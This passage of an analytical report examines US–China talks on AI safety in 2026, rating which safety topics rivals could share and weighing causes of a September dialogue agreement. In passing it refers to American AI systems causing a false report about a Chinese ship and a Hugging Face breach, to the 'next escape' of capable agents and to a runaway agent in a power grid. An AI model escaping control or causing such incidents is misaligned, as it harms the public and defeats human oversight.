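The risks of sharing vary from one safety topic to another. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) examines whether cooperating on a topic would advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or give a rival an opportunity to do harm. It concludes that shared protocols and research on verification may be suitable for cooperation. Verification here means checking a claim about an AI system, such as whether a developer ran a promised test.

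The table applies the same questions to those two topics and then to others the governments might raise. The ratings are rough judgements.

| Topic | What a rival could learn | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Shared protocols, such as a standard form for warnings | How the other government handles an emergency | Low |
| Research on verification | How to check a claim without seeing the whole model | Low, but higher once inspectors enter real facilities |
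| General advice on testing models | How to avoid misleading results | Fairly low |
| Methods for making models follow instructions | How to build a more useful model | Medium to high |
| Tests for skill at making weapons or hacking | Which skills matter most, and how to measure progress in them | High |
| A full account of a break-in | A software flaw and a way to exploit it | High until somebody repairs the flaw |

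Bessent's plan to exchange testing methods could fall anywhere from fairly low to high, depending on the detail. The two governments could compare how long they test a model and who checks the results without sharing the test questions. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri makes a related proposal in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a column in the Chinese business magazine Caixin. He thinks the talks should next cover what developers must do before they release a system. Each government could impose these duties on its own companies without handing over a design. Each would still need some way to know that the other enforced its rules, which verification research could help provide.

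### Protecting the lead

Bessent argues that the United States can cooperate and compete at once. In his speech of 10 November, reported in ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings, but that Americans should have "no illusions" about their differences with China. After Shenzhen he called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. If he is right about those attacks, his argument is persuasive, because better American models can find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them with weaker ones.

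Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, is more doubtful about what talks can achieve. He says the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes both reluctant to accept limits. He thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship can support. He does not oppose talks, however, because he thinks they could help the two governments understand the risks.

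The size of America's lead is hard to judge. Huxiu reports that on a public site where users compare answers, the best American model scores 1,503 and the best Chinese model 1,464. With that 39-point gap, the American model would win about 56 per cent of comparisons. Wang concludes that the gap has almost disappeared. But the site measures which answers people prefer, so it may miss rarer skills such as hacking. Remler says Mythos impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair", and Bessent thinks China's chip makers are many years behind.

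A lead also offers limited protection against a country's own accidents. American systems caused both the false report about the Chinese ship and the Hugging Face breach, and a larger lead over China would not have prevented either. A larger lead might make American companies more likely to be the source of the next escape, since they run the most capable agents.

### Accidents as a shared interest

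The case for cooperation is that neither country would want a war started by an AI error, whichever was ahead. China's government took this position in a 2021 paper on military AI, which warned of "strategic miscalculation" and the escalation of conflicts, according to War on the Rocks. The danger may be growing on the Chinese side. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's military wants to use AI to decide faster than its opponents. He expects deadly AI mistakes to recur until a catastrophe makes everyone reconsider, and wants researchers to work out in detail how an AI error could start or widen a war.

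Chinese officials and scholars mostly support talks if the two countries take part as equals. At the dinner where Bessent spoke, China's ambassador, Xie Feng, said the two presidents wanted a relationship of respect, fairness and reciprocity, according to ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026). He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told Global Times that the United States needed to take concrete steps over the restrictions it had just introduced. Cui Fan, an economist in Beijing, said in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) that Washington seems to want to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage.

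Cui's description matches what Bessent says himself, but they disagree about whether China should accept it. A Chinese leader who feared only American dominance would have little reason to help make American AI safer, while one who also feared a runaway AI agent in a Chinese power grid would want a warning even from a stronger rival. Global Times belongs to the Communist Party's newspaper group, so the scholars it quotes are a good guide to the official position but not to private doubts.

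### Whether AI failures produced the September agreement

Wang suggests from the timing that the ship incident led to the agreement. CNN revealed the incident on 18 September, Bessent and He met on 20 September, and the governments published their texts within a week. Wang acknowledges that neither government has connected the two. When reporters asked China's foreign ministry about the ship, its spokesperson claimed not to know about it.

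The proposal was probably not devised in just two days, since American officials had been discussing a channel since May. The ship incident happened in the spring, so it could have influenced them before it became public, but the officials who spoke to the Los Angeles Times gave Mythos as the reason. The Hugging Face breach came in July, too late to have started the discussions, though it may have made them more urgent and given negotiators a clear example of an incident.

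Trade bargaining is a strong rival explanation. China's Commerce Ministry announced that He and Bessent had held the first AI dialogue within the two countries' trade consultations, according to NBD's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下，双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). The same round covered tariff cuts, new boards for trade and investment, and an extension of an earlier trade arrangement. The trade setting explains why finance and trade officials lead the AI talks, but not why they chose an incident channel. There is also no public evidence that either side made tariff concessions to get one.

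Summits matter too, since leaders like to have something to announce and a promise to talk is easy to make. Almost every step since 2023 has come at or just before a meeting of the two presidents. But a summit is not enough by itself. Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, before Mythos existed, and announced no AI channel.

The most likely explanation combines these causes. Alarm about a powerful model put AI on the agenda, the summer's failures may have strengthened the case for a warning line, and the trade talks and the September summit provided the negotiators and the deadline. Fear of accidents probably contributed, but the evidence does not show that it would have been enough on its own.

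The next few months could provide a better test of whether the US and China value their AI talks independently of trade. The trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. If the truce lapses and the two governments keep exchanging warnings about AI, they probably do. If a dispute over tariffs or chips ends the AI talks as well, the talks were mostly a product of the trade negotiations.
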